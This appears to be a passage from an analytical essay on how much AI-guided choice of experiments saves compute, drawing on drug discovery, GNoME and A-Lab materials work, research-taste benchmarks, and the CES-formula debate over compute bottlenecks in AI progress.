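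This account is plausible but hard to check. No company can give thousands of drug candidates to people just to measure the correlation, so estimates of predictive validity are mostly educated guesses. Approvals picked up from about 2012, which is some evidence for the account. Scannell and Bosley attribute the increase to better models of rare diseases and cancer subtypes with simple genetic causes.

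### Genetic evidence and AI-discovered drugs

Companies can use human genetic data to judge a drug target before any trial. If people born with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may prevent it. Minikel and colleagues estimate that drugs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials and win approval as drugs without it. A company that would otherwise need ten programmes per approval would need about four with genetic support. The advantage grows with confidence about which gene is responsible, but hardly depends on how large the gene's effect is.

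These figures come from past programmes, most of which companies didn't choose for genetic reasons. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore warns that the benefit for future programmes is uncertain, though newer methods might increase it. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found that genetic evidence also predicted later successes for diseases caused by a single gene.

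The record of AI-discovered drugs is less encouraging. Jayatunga and colleagues looked at 75 such drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 with phase I results had succeeded, or 87%, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase II, *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that four of ten succeeded, about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

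The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a convincing explanation for the difference. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. That depends on the disease, so even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if it has the wrong target.

Even the phase I advantage may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most of these programmes work on well-understood targets and types of molecule, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

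If the phase I advantage is real, though, some of it would remain after phase II. With a phase II success rate of 40%, 35% of AI-discovered drugs would pass both phases, compared with 16% to 26% of drugs in general. That would be 1.3 to 2.2 times the general rate, assuming the additional drugs that survive phase I do as well in phase II as the others.

Results for individual drugs are mixed. Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug against a target that AI also found, was well tolerated in a phase IIa trial of 71 patients with a severe lung disease, and *Redefining drug discovery* reports a benefit that increased with the dose. But *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) notes that Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested it would not work well. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes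 that the developers of another drug, DSP-1181, dropped it after phase I despite good safety results. The review concludes that AI has so far mainly sped up the work before trials.

### How GNoME learned to predict stable crystals

Materials researchers use computers to look for new crystals. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same atoms has lower energy. Researchers can estimate this energy with density functional theory, an approximate method from quantum mechanics. Each calculation takes a lot of computing time, so they want to run it only on promising candidates.

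In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks called GNoME to predict the energies of candidate crystals. In each of six rounds, the team used the networks to pick candidates, calculated their energies, and used the results as training data for the next round. The table gives the share of calculated candidates that were stable compared with the materials in an existing database.

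| What the network saw | Hit rate at the start | Hit rate after six rounds | Calculations per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crystal structure | Under 6% | Over 80% | From more than 17 to fewer than 1.3 |
| Chemical formula only | Under 3% | 33% | From more than 33 to about 3 |

(With only the formula, the team had to try 100 random structures for each candidate, so these hits took much more computing.)

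This is the clearest case so far of a saving that compounds. Each round of choices supplied data that improved the next, and the calculations needed per stable crystal fell more than 13-fold. But the saving was limited, because at a hit rate above 80%, even perfect choices could reduce the calculations per stable crystal by at most another fifth. The networks' accuracy also improved as a power law with the amount of data, so each further gain of the same size needed much more data than the last.

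GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many were not stable when also compared with one another, so 381,000 remained on the final list, alongside about 40,000 already known. Other scientists had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals, so at least some of the predictions were right.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence that the entries they reviewed included compounds that were new, possible to make and useful. More than 18,000 of the entries contain radioactive elements that exist only in tiny amounts. In many others, two nearly identical metals occupy separate positions in a regular pattern. In a real crystal, the two metals would mix at random, often producing a known type of compound. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known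 counterpart for each.

The energy calculations favour regular patterns because they apply at absolute zero, while chemists make crystals in furnaces, where heat favours disorder. GNoME learned to predict the results of these calculations extremely well, including the wrong results.

### Making the predicted crystals

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published the same day as the GNoME results, describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tries to make such crystals. It mixes and heats powders, measures the product with X-rays, and chooses the next recipe itself. In 17 days it tried 353 recipes for 57 target compounds. About 30% of the recipes worked, and the laboratory made 36 of the targets.

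Thirty of these came from recipes that a program proposed by analogy with published ones. For six others, all the first recipes failed completely, and the laboratory succeeded by using results from the failures. It recorded which pairs of ingredients react and what they form, so it could skip any recipe whose outcome could be determined from that record. This cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80% for some targets. The record thus showed how candidates were related, in the sense used in earlier sections.

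The figures above are corrected from the original article, which reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds in which the metals mix at random, and most of the rest were already in the literature. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* automatically compared 43 products with a database of known crystals and found close geometric matches for all of them.

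In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues stood by 36 of the results, called four inconclusive, and removed one compound that had been mistakenly included in the training data. They explained that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily to science. The A-Lab therefore showed that a robot can make many compounds it has no recipe for, but its results are poor evidence that the predictions lead to compounds new to science.

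In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed an ordered crystal of the predicted composition, though not always with the predicted structure. Three of the eight were new compounds, or about one for every 11 attempts. Most of the other 26 attempts produced a disordered material or separated into several substances. Of 31 candidates that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

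Results vary enormously between groups of candidates, as the next table shows. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe all of these tests.

| Candidates | Attempted | Made | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family with a fixed number of electrons | 16 | 15 | Predicted structure, not reported before |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | Any of the predicted compounds |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | Ordered or partly disordered, new or not |
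| Compounds from several databases | 34 | 8 | Ordered crystal, new or not |
| The same, new compounds only | 34 | 3 | Predicted structure, not reported before |

The first group probably did so well because chemists understand that family and its members were predicted to be stable by a wide margin. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that simple checks could pick out similar candidates in their own list. They kept only those that were unlikely to be disordered according to a separate program, were stable according to one database, and had structures that atomic vibrations would not break apart. Eleven of the 34 passed, including all eight that formed, so testing only those 11 would have raised the hit rate from 24% to 73%. But the team chose the checks after seeing the results, so the checks may work less well on new candidates.

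Researchers have predicted far more materials than they have made. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) notes that one database lists 21 forms of silicon dioxide with almost the lowest possible energy, so chemists cannot choose which crystals to try by low energy alone. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) says that automated laboratories have not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. Even a new crystal that chemists can make is of little use unless it conducts, stores energy or does something else people need.

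### Self-driving laboratories

Once chemists can make a material, they have to find the best composition and conditions. Self-driving laboratories automate this search, usually with the same Bayesian methods that are used to tune AI models. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published acceleration factors, the number of experiments a reference method needs divided by the number the guided method needs. The factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

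The factors tend to be larger when there are more settings to adjust. The lowest comes from a search over a single temperature, in which human experts did almost as well. In the highest, 100 guided steps matched 10,000 random ones, though this was a simulation based on experimental data. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments further. One team looking for tough 3D-printed structures needed ten times fewer experiments when computer simulations informed its search than without them.

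In a contest to maximize the yield of a chemical reaction, 50 expert chemists got 15% higher yields than a Bayesian optimization program in the first five experiments, presumably because of their knowledge of chemistry. By the fifteenth experiment, the program was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, but none of the chemists found them.

The advantage over random search usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then shrinks, because random search eventually finds good candidates too.

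Guided search can also do much worse than random search. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, simulated searches through four sets of 2,121 catalysts whose performance earlier experiments had measured. The best guided searches were about 20 times as fast as random choice, but some needed more than 20 times as many experiments. The results depended heavily on the goal:

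- To find any one of the 21 best catalysts, guided search was typically only two to five times as fast. Random choice finds one after about 96 tests on average, and the programs needed 10 to 100 tests just to learn enough to choose well.
- To find nearly all of the 21, it was often three to ten times as fast, and sometimes 20.
- To learn to predict the performance of every catalyst, random choice was usually as good or better.

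A program that always tested the catalysts whose results it predicted with the least certainty was slower than random choice at finding good ones. A program that concentrated on promising catalysts predicted the rest badly, because it gathered little information about them. This matters for an AI lab that wants both to find improvements and to learn what works, because the best experiments for one purpose may be poor ones for the other.

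Rohr and colleagues also point out that their factors cover only one step. A printer made the catalysts a whole batch at a time, so choosing them one by one reduced the number of measurements but not the time spent making them. The whole process would therefore speed up by less than 20-fold.

### When a saving carries through

In both fields, the largest savings come in the early stages of discovery and mostly disappear in later ones. Docking raises the hit rate perhaps 80-fold, but most drugs still fail in trials. GNoME needed one-thirteenth as many calculations per stable crystal, but most attempts by chemists who work from databases of such predictions still fail.

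One reason is that making a stage cheaper can't save more than that stage's share of the total cost, just as confirmation costs limit the savings from better picking. If early research makes up 30% of the cost of an approved drug, making it free saves only 30%. Doubling the share of drugs that succeed in trials would save about half the total cost, because the company would need half as many candidates in trials and at every earlier stage.

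Each stage tests something the previous one left out. Docking doesn't account for the rest of the body, phase I trials don't test whether the drug works, and the energy calculations for materials leave out the effects of heat. A program that gets better at passing one test therefore produces more candidates that fail the next, unless the results of the two tests agree closely.

Genetic evidence is the best counterexample. It comes from human disease, which the final trials also study, and its 2.6-fold advantage lasts through approval. The 15 successes out of 16 in one chemical family show that computed predictions can also succeed in the laboratory if researchers choose candidates for which the calculations are reliable. A large early saving can therefore last, but its size is a poor predictor of whether it will.

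AI labs have a similar problem, because small training runs leave out whatever changes at scale, as the retests by Zhao and colleagues showed. An AI agent that found a thousand improvements to a tiny model would mostly add to the list of changes that need testing on larger models.

But AI labs, unlike drug companies, can run some rejected ideas at full size alongside the promising ones, measure how well the small runs predicted the results, and then improve the small runs. A drug company's version of this check would take a decade and require giving patients untested drugs. A lab's takes weeks, though the lab would have to repeat it as its models grew.

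## Whether people and AI models can tell in advance which experiments will pay

Docking programs and GNoME's networks rank candidates before anyone tests them. AI researchers mostly rely on their own judgement to choose experiments, and since 2025 several groups have tried to measure how good that judgement is. On tests of predicting results, the best AI models now outscore the researchers who took them. The models are much worse at telling which proposals experts prefer. Only a few studies have checked whether a model's choices save compute.

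### Three ways to test taste

*TastyBench*, a test that Parv Mahajan and two co-authors published in December 2025, divides research taste into strategic taste (picking which mountain to climb) and tactical taste (choosing how to climb it). Testers have turned these into tasks with scores in three main ways:

- **Ranking proposals.** The tester compares a model's ranking with experts' preferences or with how influential each piece of work became. This can cover strategic taste, but experts can be wrong and influential work isn't always good.
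- **Predicting results.** The tester can check these answers against real runs. But a good forecaster isn't necessarily a good chooser, because an experiment whose result everyone can predict teaches nobody anything.
- **Choosing the next step.** This is closest to a researcher's daily work. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the other options would have turned out unless someone runs them all.

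### How much researchers differ

Forecasters have mostly had to rely on opinion. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress might speed up, a top researcher, three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, a researcher at the 90th percentile has about 1.7 times the median's taste, and the top researcher has about twice the taste of the one at the 90th percentile. In a survey with twelve respondents, the gap per standard deviation was about as large between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, which roughly supports a constant factor. But these answers are impressions, and the modellers put little weight on them.

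Star researchers at leading labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but their skill at choosing experiments may differ far less. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains why. Suppose a lab has room for ten large experiments, and a star would get insights from three of them while a very good researcher would get insights from two. The star needs 3.3 experiments per insight and the other researcher needs five, a 1.5-fold difference. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't close the gap, because they would find the same two insights. The third insight could improve a product with nearly a billion users, so the lab will pay a great deal for it. Stars may also be paid for knowing the results of rivals' expensive experiments, rather than for their taste.

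Direct tests suggest that predicting results is hard even for specialists. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers which of two ideas from their own area had scored better on a set of benchmarks. (This is Jiaxin Wen, not the Wen who retested optimisers.) Panels of five voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Members of the same panel agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce. They matched their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

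Researchers did better in *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where each question describes an artificial dataset and three training recipes, and the task is to pick the recipe that will do best. Ten machine-learning researchers averaged 51% on 50 questions, compared with 33% for guessing. The best scored 66%, but this is weak evidence of a large difference in skill, because the luckiest of ten equally good researchers would still have scored about 62%.

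### Predicting results

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for the task, using 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers, and tested it on 1,585 other pairs. It was right on 77% of the test pairs. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, it was right on 29 (64.4%) and the experts were right on 22, so the model led by only seven pairs.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than chance. That may be too harsh, because they showed the model each pair in both orders and counted it as wrong if its answer changed. A program that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%.

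To prevent the model from remembering the answers, every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. But the correct answers came from published comparisons, which often favour the authors' own method because the methods were tuned unequally. A model could therefore score well by learning which kinds of method authors promote, even if some of those methods would lose a fair test. On unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, accuracy fell to 63.6%. That figure is probably a better guide to how much such a model would help a lab.

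ArchitectureIQ avoids both problems, because its datasets are new and its creators ran every recipe with ten random seeds. The leading models scored about 76% on all 500 questions. They scored 85% to 87% on questions where only the optimiser differed, but only 58% to 61% on questions about network design. GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on the network design questions. The best human scored 65%.

The models also gave too little weight to the data. When changing only the dataset changed which recipe won, their accuracy fell to 46–50%, because they usually gave the same answer for both datasets. A simple statistical formula fitted to similar questions got 74%, so much of the models' skill may amount to a few good rules about learning rates.

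A lab also needs to know how much an idea will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight data-science competitions. Five models then predicted the new score from the code and a description of each change. The best, Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions correlated with the results at 0.7. By the selection formula from earlier, the change it ranked highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best one.

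That correlation would probably be lower in a real lab. Half of the changes were meant to make the score worse, which spread out the results and made good and bad changes easier to tell apart. If the effects of a lab's candidate changes varied half as much and the model's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.7 to about 0.44. The competitions are also old and public, so the models' training data may include what works in them.

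### Agreeing with experts

Some of the most important research decisions have no score to predict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings.

At first, the researchers hardly agreed. Two of them preferred the same proposal 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement among those who felt strongly confident was 68%. The final test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' ratings matched the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs, and the best model, Fable 5, matched it on 60%.

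People therefore outperform models on this test and lose to them on the other two, as the table shows.

| Task | Guessing | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two ideas scored better, 45 pairs, Wen and colleagues | 50% | 49% | 64% |
| Which of three training recipes is best, Ren and colleagues | 33% | 51% on average | 76% |
| Which of two proposals an expert prefers, Baig and colleagues | 50% | 77% | 60% |

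People predict better than AI models only where the right answer is another person's opinion. Experts may recognise importance that benchmark scores don't capture, or they may just share a background and assumptions. TASTE can't show which explanation is right, because nobody carried out the proposals. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views of what matters. Experiments could settle the first kind but not the second. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal.

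Fable 5's low score also reflects poor results on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of these 18. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Better instructions might therefore close part of the gap with people.

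TastyBench uses citations instead of experts' opinions to measure the value of research ideas. It covers 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning and measures how quickly each one gathered citations over its first 15 months. Three leading models of late 2025 ranked the ideas from short descriptions, but their rankings hardly matched the citation counts. Longer summaries didn't help much. Citations are a poor measure of value, since they also depend on fame and timing. All the papers had also received at least 20 citations, so the test left out most of the failures a lab would want to avoid.

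Other tests score models on how well they match what researchers did. One from August 2026 showed models the main finding of a safety paper and gave them up to 64 guesses at the paper's other experiments. Models averaged between 2.5 and 6.5 of the eight hidden experiments for one paper, but no model averaged more than two of seven for another. With 64 guesses, a model can do well by listing everything plausible, whereas a lab has to choose which experiments to run. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the same topics and types of method as researchers but rarely the same concrete plan. This doesn't show that the models' plans were worse, because nobody ran them.

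### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested models on this kind of choice using its own researchers' sessions. It found 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, showed models only what had happened up to then, and asked them what to do next. Another model judged whether the researcher or the tested model had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, that rise is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

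The test favours the models in two ways. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. The judge also had the session's outcome, which revealed the researcher's mistake, while the model's suggestion was never tried, so no failure could count against it. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model that replaced the researcher at every step would make the better choice more than half the time only if the researcher's choice could have been better at more than two thirds of the steps.

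Running every option avoids relying on such guesses. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose five small experiments at a time, predict the results, and rank the experiments. Other agents then attempted all 415. The model's top-ranked experiment was judged the most valuable of the five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, there was no clear evidence that it was better than the first experiment the model had written down. The judges were again AI models that had seen the results, and they tended to prefer experiments that came out as predicted, so the scores may reward safe choices.

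Researchers also have to decide when to stop a run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could forecast the outcome of training runs after a fifth of the budget had been used. The models sometimes predicted changes that the training curves didn't yet show. But for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, choosing runs by these forecasts was no better than keeping whichever runs were currently ahead.

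### Measuring the compute saved

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much time a research agent saves when a language model chooses which experiments to run. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, the model picked one, and only that one ran. On 20 machine-learning tasks, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score that otherwise took 24, a 1.6-fold saving.

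Another agent tried all 15 candidates and kept the best, counting only the time used by the winner. It scored 0.748, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. Choosing at random scored 0.684, choosing with the language model scored 0.711, and letting the chooser run small pilot experiments first scored 0.729. The chooser with pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would give. Even with perfect choice, the agent fell well short of the best published results. To get closer, it would need better candidates or a chooser that looked more than one step ahead.

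*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the broadest test of this kind. It has eight unpublished research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model, each with a limit of 40 hours on one chip. The person or model being tested only designs and interprets experiments. The same coding agent runs everyone's experiments, so programming skill hardly matters. At least two experts, 24 in all, attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

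The best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, needed about 14 times as much as the expert. Since December 2025, the compute advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months.

Final scores have improved far more slowly. Opus 5.5's gain over the starting point was only 14% larger than the best expert's. As in the tuning competition, a small lead in score means a large saving in compute. A lab that cares about the final recipe's quality would see a much smaller advantage.

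The tasks also suited the models. Opus 5.0's advantage fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, as in research without an agreed measure. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The strongest experts first measured the noise between runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new seed. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature, either in 540 of the models' final submissions or in the human submissions.

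More thinking between experiments may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the result is also consistent with no gain. In Bansal and colleagues' test, more reasoning raised the share of the variation that Opus 5.5 explained from 35% to 49%. More reasoning made almost no difference in ArchitectureIQ, perhaps because intuition about network designs is hard to improve by reasoning.

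### What a modest edge is worth

A predictor that is often wrong can still save many runs if ideas are cheap to propose. Suppose that one idea in 25 works, that one run is enough to show whether it does, and that a model gives every idea a score before any run. The model's accuracy is how often a random good idea scores higher than a random dud. If the scores of good ideas and duds follow normal distributions with the same spread, the averages of the two groups are

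gap = √2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At 77% accuracy, the gap is 1.04. The table gives the runs needed per success if the lab runs only the ideas with the highest scores. Without the model, it needs 25.

| Accuracy | Better of each two ideas | Best tenth | Best hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 | 14 | 11 |
| 64% | 20 | 12 | 7.9 |
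| 77% | 16 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 14 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 13 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

At 64% accuracy, roughly that of Wen and colleagues' model on unpublished ideas, the lab halves the runs it needs per success by testing only the tenth of ideas ranked highest. At 77%, it cuts them nearly fourfold. The same predictor saves more when it has more ideas to choose from. The lab also loses good ideas this way. At 77%, the top tenth contains only 38% of the ideas that work, so the lab needs about 66 proposals per success instead of 25. This hardly matters if an AI system can write proposals for almost nothing.

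These savings shrink when successes have to be confirmed. If confirming a success takes as much compute as ten runs, each success takes 35 units of compute without the model. Testing only the tenth of experiments that the model ranks highest then cuts compute per success by a factor of 1.6 at 64% accuracy and 2.1 at 77%.

The last column of the table is the least certain, because it depends on the highest scores being as reliable as the rest. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) gives some encouraging evidence from the search for faster versions of small programs that run on AI chips. Testing only the 1% of versions that a small language model ranked highest was enough to find one within 30% of the best speedup. But the model underestimated the fastest versions, which a lab most wants to find.

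The lab also needs hundreds of different ideas to choose from. In Kanke's experiment, 44% of the proposals were follow-ups that a model would list after reading only the original paper. For one paper, all four larger models wrote down the same experiment first, whether each worked alone or as a team. If a hundred proposals contain only ten distinct ideas, the lab is choosing among only ten.

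## Whether a fixed stock of compute caps software-only acceleration

Forecasters often use a formula from economics to estimate how much faster a lab's software would improve if the lab had unlimited AI researchers but no new chips. Some versions of the formula give a speedup of only about sixfold.

### The formula and its ceiling

Economists use the constant-elasticity (CES) production function to describe how workers and machines together produce goods. For AI research with equal weights on the two inputs, it is

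Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, and L is research labour, including the work of AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = √(KL), so a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast, and adding labour can speed it up without limit. Below zero, research needs both inputs, and a shortage of either holds it back.

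If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and only the compute term is left. With K still at 1,

top speed = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

The ceiling is 32 times today's pace (2^5) at ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 times (2^2.5) at ρ = −0.4. The table shows how the pace approaches these ceilings.

| Labour compared with today | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
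| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI based its case against a long software-only acceleration on this ceiling. Its researchers knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they borrowed one from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This elasticity, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, means that firms use about 0.7% more machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. Epoch AI concluded that the acceleration would fade before software had become ten times as efficient.

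The formula alone doesn't imply this, because it limits the speed of progress and not the total. A lab running at 5.7 times today's pace would eventually pass a tenfold improvement. The conclusion also requires that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to slow research even at its top speed.

### Is the ceiling really that low?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, thinks ρ in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Estimates for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Applied to AI research, they would put the top speed between about 2 and 100 times today's pace, but Davidson gives several reasons not to rely on them.

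They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software-only acceleration would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, which is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of exactly 5.7, but the true ceiling could just as well be lower as higher.

Studies of longer periods also tend to find a higher ρ, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make use of whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. They might be able to plan a reorganisation that quickly, but they would need experiments to find out whether it produced better models.

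Labour can in principle replace compute completely, since AI researchers could do all the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. This doesn't help when the number of chips is fixed, because the AI researchers run on chips too and would use far more compute doing the arithmetic in their heads than the training run itself would use.

A more important objection is that the economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a small survey that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if all of a lab's researchers were as good as its best one. That is already slightly above the ceiling at ρ = −0.4, and the best human researchers are surely not the best possible. A sceptic can reply that these were guesses, and that a brilliant researcher still has to wait for results.

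Davidson also argues that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. This doubles K in the formula, which also doubles the top speed.

The sceptic's best answer is that the lab needs experiments close in size to its largest training runs. If the lab uses better algorithms to train a more capable frontier model with the same compute, an experiment using 1% of that compute takes as many chips as before. Small experiments can also miss important ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value became clear only as models grew.

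Davidson replies that if this argument were right, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. But research staff and total compute grew enormously over the same period, which may have compensated. The larger runs may also have produced part of the measured progress, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of that progress came from a few changes that work better at scale. And because total compute kept growing, the decade is poor evidence about what would happen if it stopped.

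Some routes to better AI may need few large experiments. A lab could improve the software around its models, or use today's models to produce better training data. Davidson points out that only one such route has to work, whereas the CES formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input. Davidson's argument is plausible for the first few improvements, but the easiest route may stop yielding improvements, and producing training data with AI models also uses a lot of compute.

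Finally, Davidson finds the implied ceilings hard to believe. A top speed below 10 seems implausible to him, and even one below 30 seems doubtful, because unlimited researchers with the same chips could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, make every part of the code more efficient, and design much better experiments. Several of these are forms of experiment selection, so his estimate of ρ depends partly on how much compute better selection can save. Someone who expects it to save little has less reason to accept a high ceiling.

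### What the 10% to 40% estimate means

In May 2025 Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so nearly all of the growth would have to come from software.

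If software efficiency now improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, a lab would have to make five years of progress in one. Under the formula, averaging five times today's pace would take about 55 times today's labour at ρ = −0.2 and about 1,700 times at ρ = −0.4, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But Epoch AI's likely range is 2-fold to 50-fold a year. The lab would need to make only about three years of progress in one if the current rate is 50-fold, but nearly 17 if it is 2-fold, which no amount of labour could deliver at ρ = −0.4.

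Davidson describes the choice between −0.2 and 0 as unimportant until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference, because with 1,000 times today's labour, the pace is already 32 times today's at 0 and 10 times at −0.2.

### Where selection enters the formula

The CES formula has no separate term for skill at choosing experiments. We could count it as labour, because choosing is something researchers do, or we could count it as compute, because a well-chosen run teaches the lab as much as several badly chosen ones. Suppose a lab becomes ten times better at choosing. The two versions are

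counted as labour: Y = [½K^ρ + ½(10L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

counted as compute: Y = [½(10K)^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the first version, the top speed stays at 2^(−1/ρ) because the labour term would vanish anyway. In the second, the top speed rises tenfold.

| Selection | Pace with today's labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.2, no improvement | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| ρ = −0.2, tenfold, counted as labour | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
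| ρ = −0.2, tenfold, counted as compute | 2.8 | 60 | 320 |
| ρ = −0.4, no improvement | 1 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| ρ = −0.4, tenfold, counted as labour | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| ρ = −0.4, tenfold, counted as compute | 2.4 | 39 | 57 |

The two versions give the same result with today's labour, because the two inputs have equal weight. A lab could therefore see its research speed up as it chose experiments better and still not know whether it faced a ceiling. With 1,000 times the labour and ρ = −0.4, the two versions differ by a factor of more than seven.

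The compute version fits the earlier arithmetic better. Needing a tenth as many runs per insight is like having ten times as many chips, if the lab has enough labour to set up and interpret the runs. In the TasteVal experiment, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Opus 5.5. If that advantage held across research, it would raise a ceiling of 32 to about 74.

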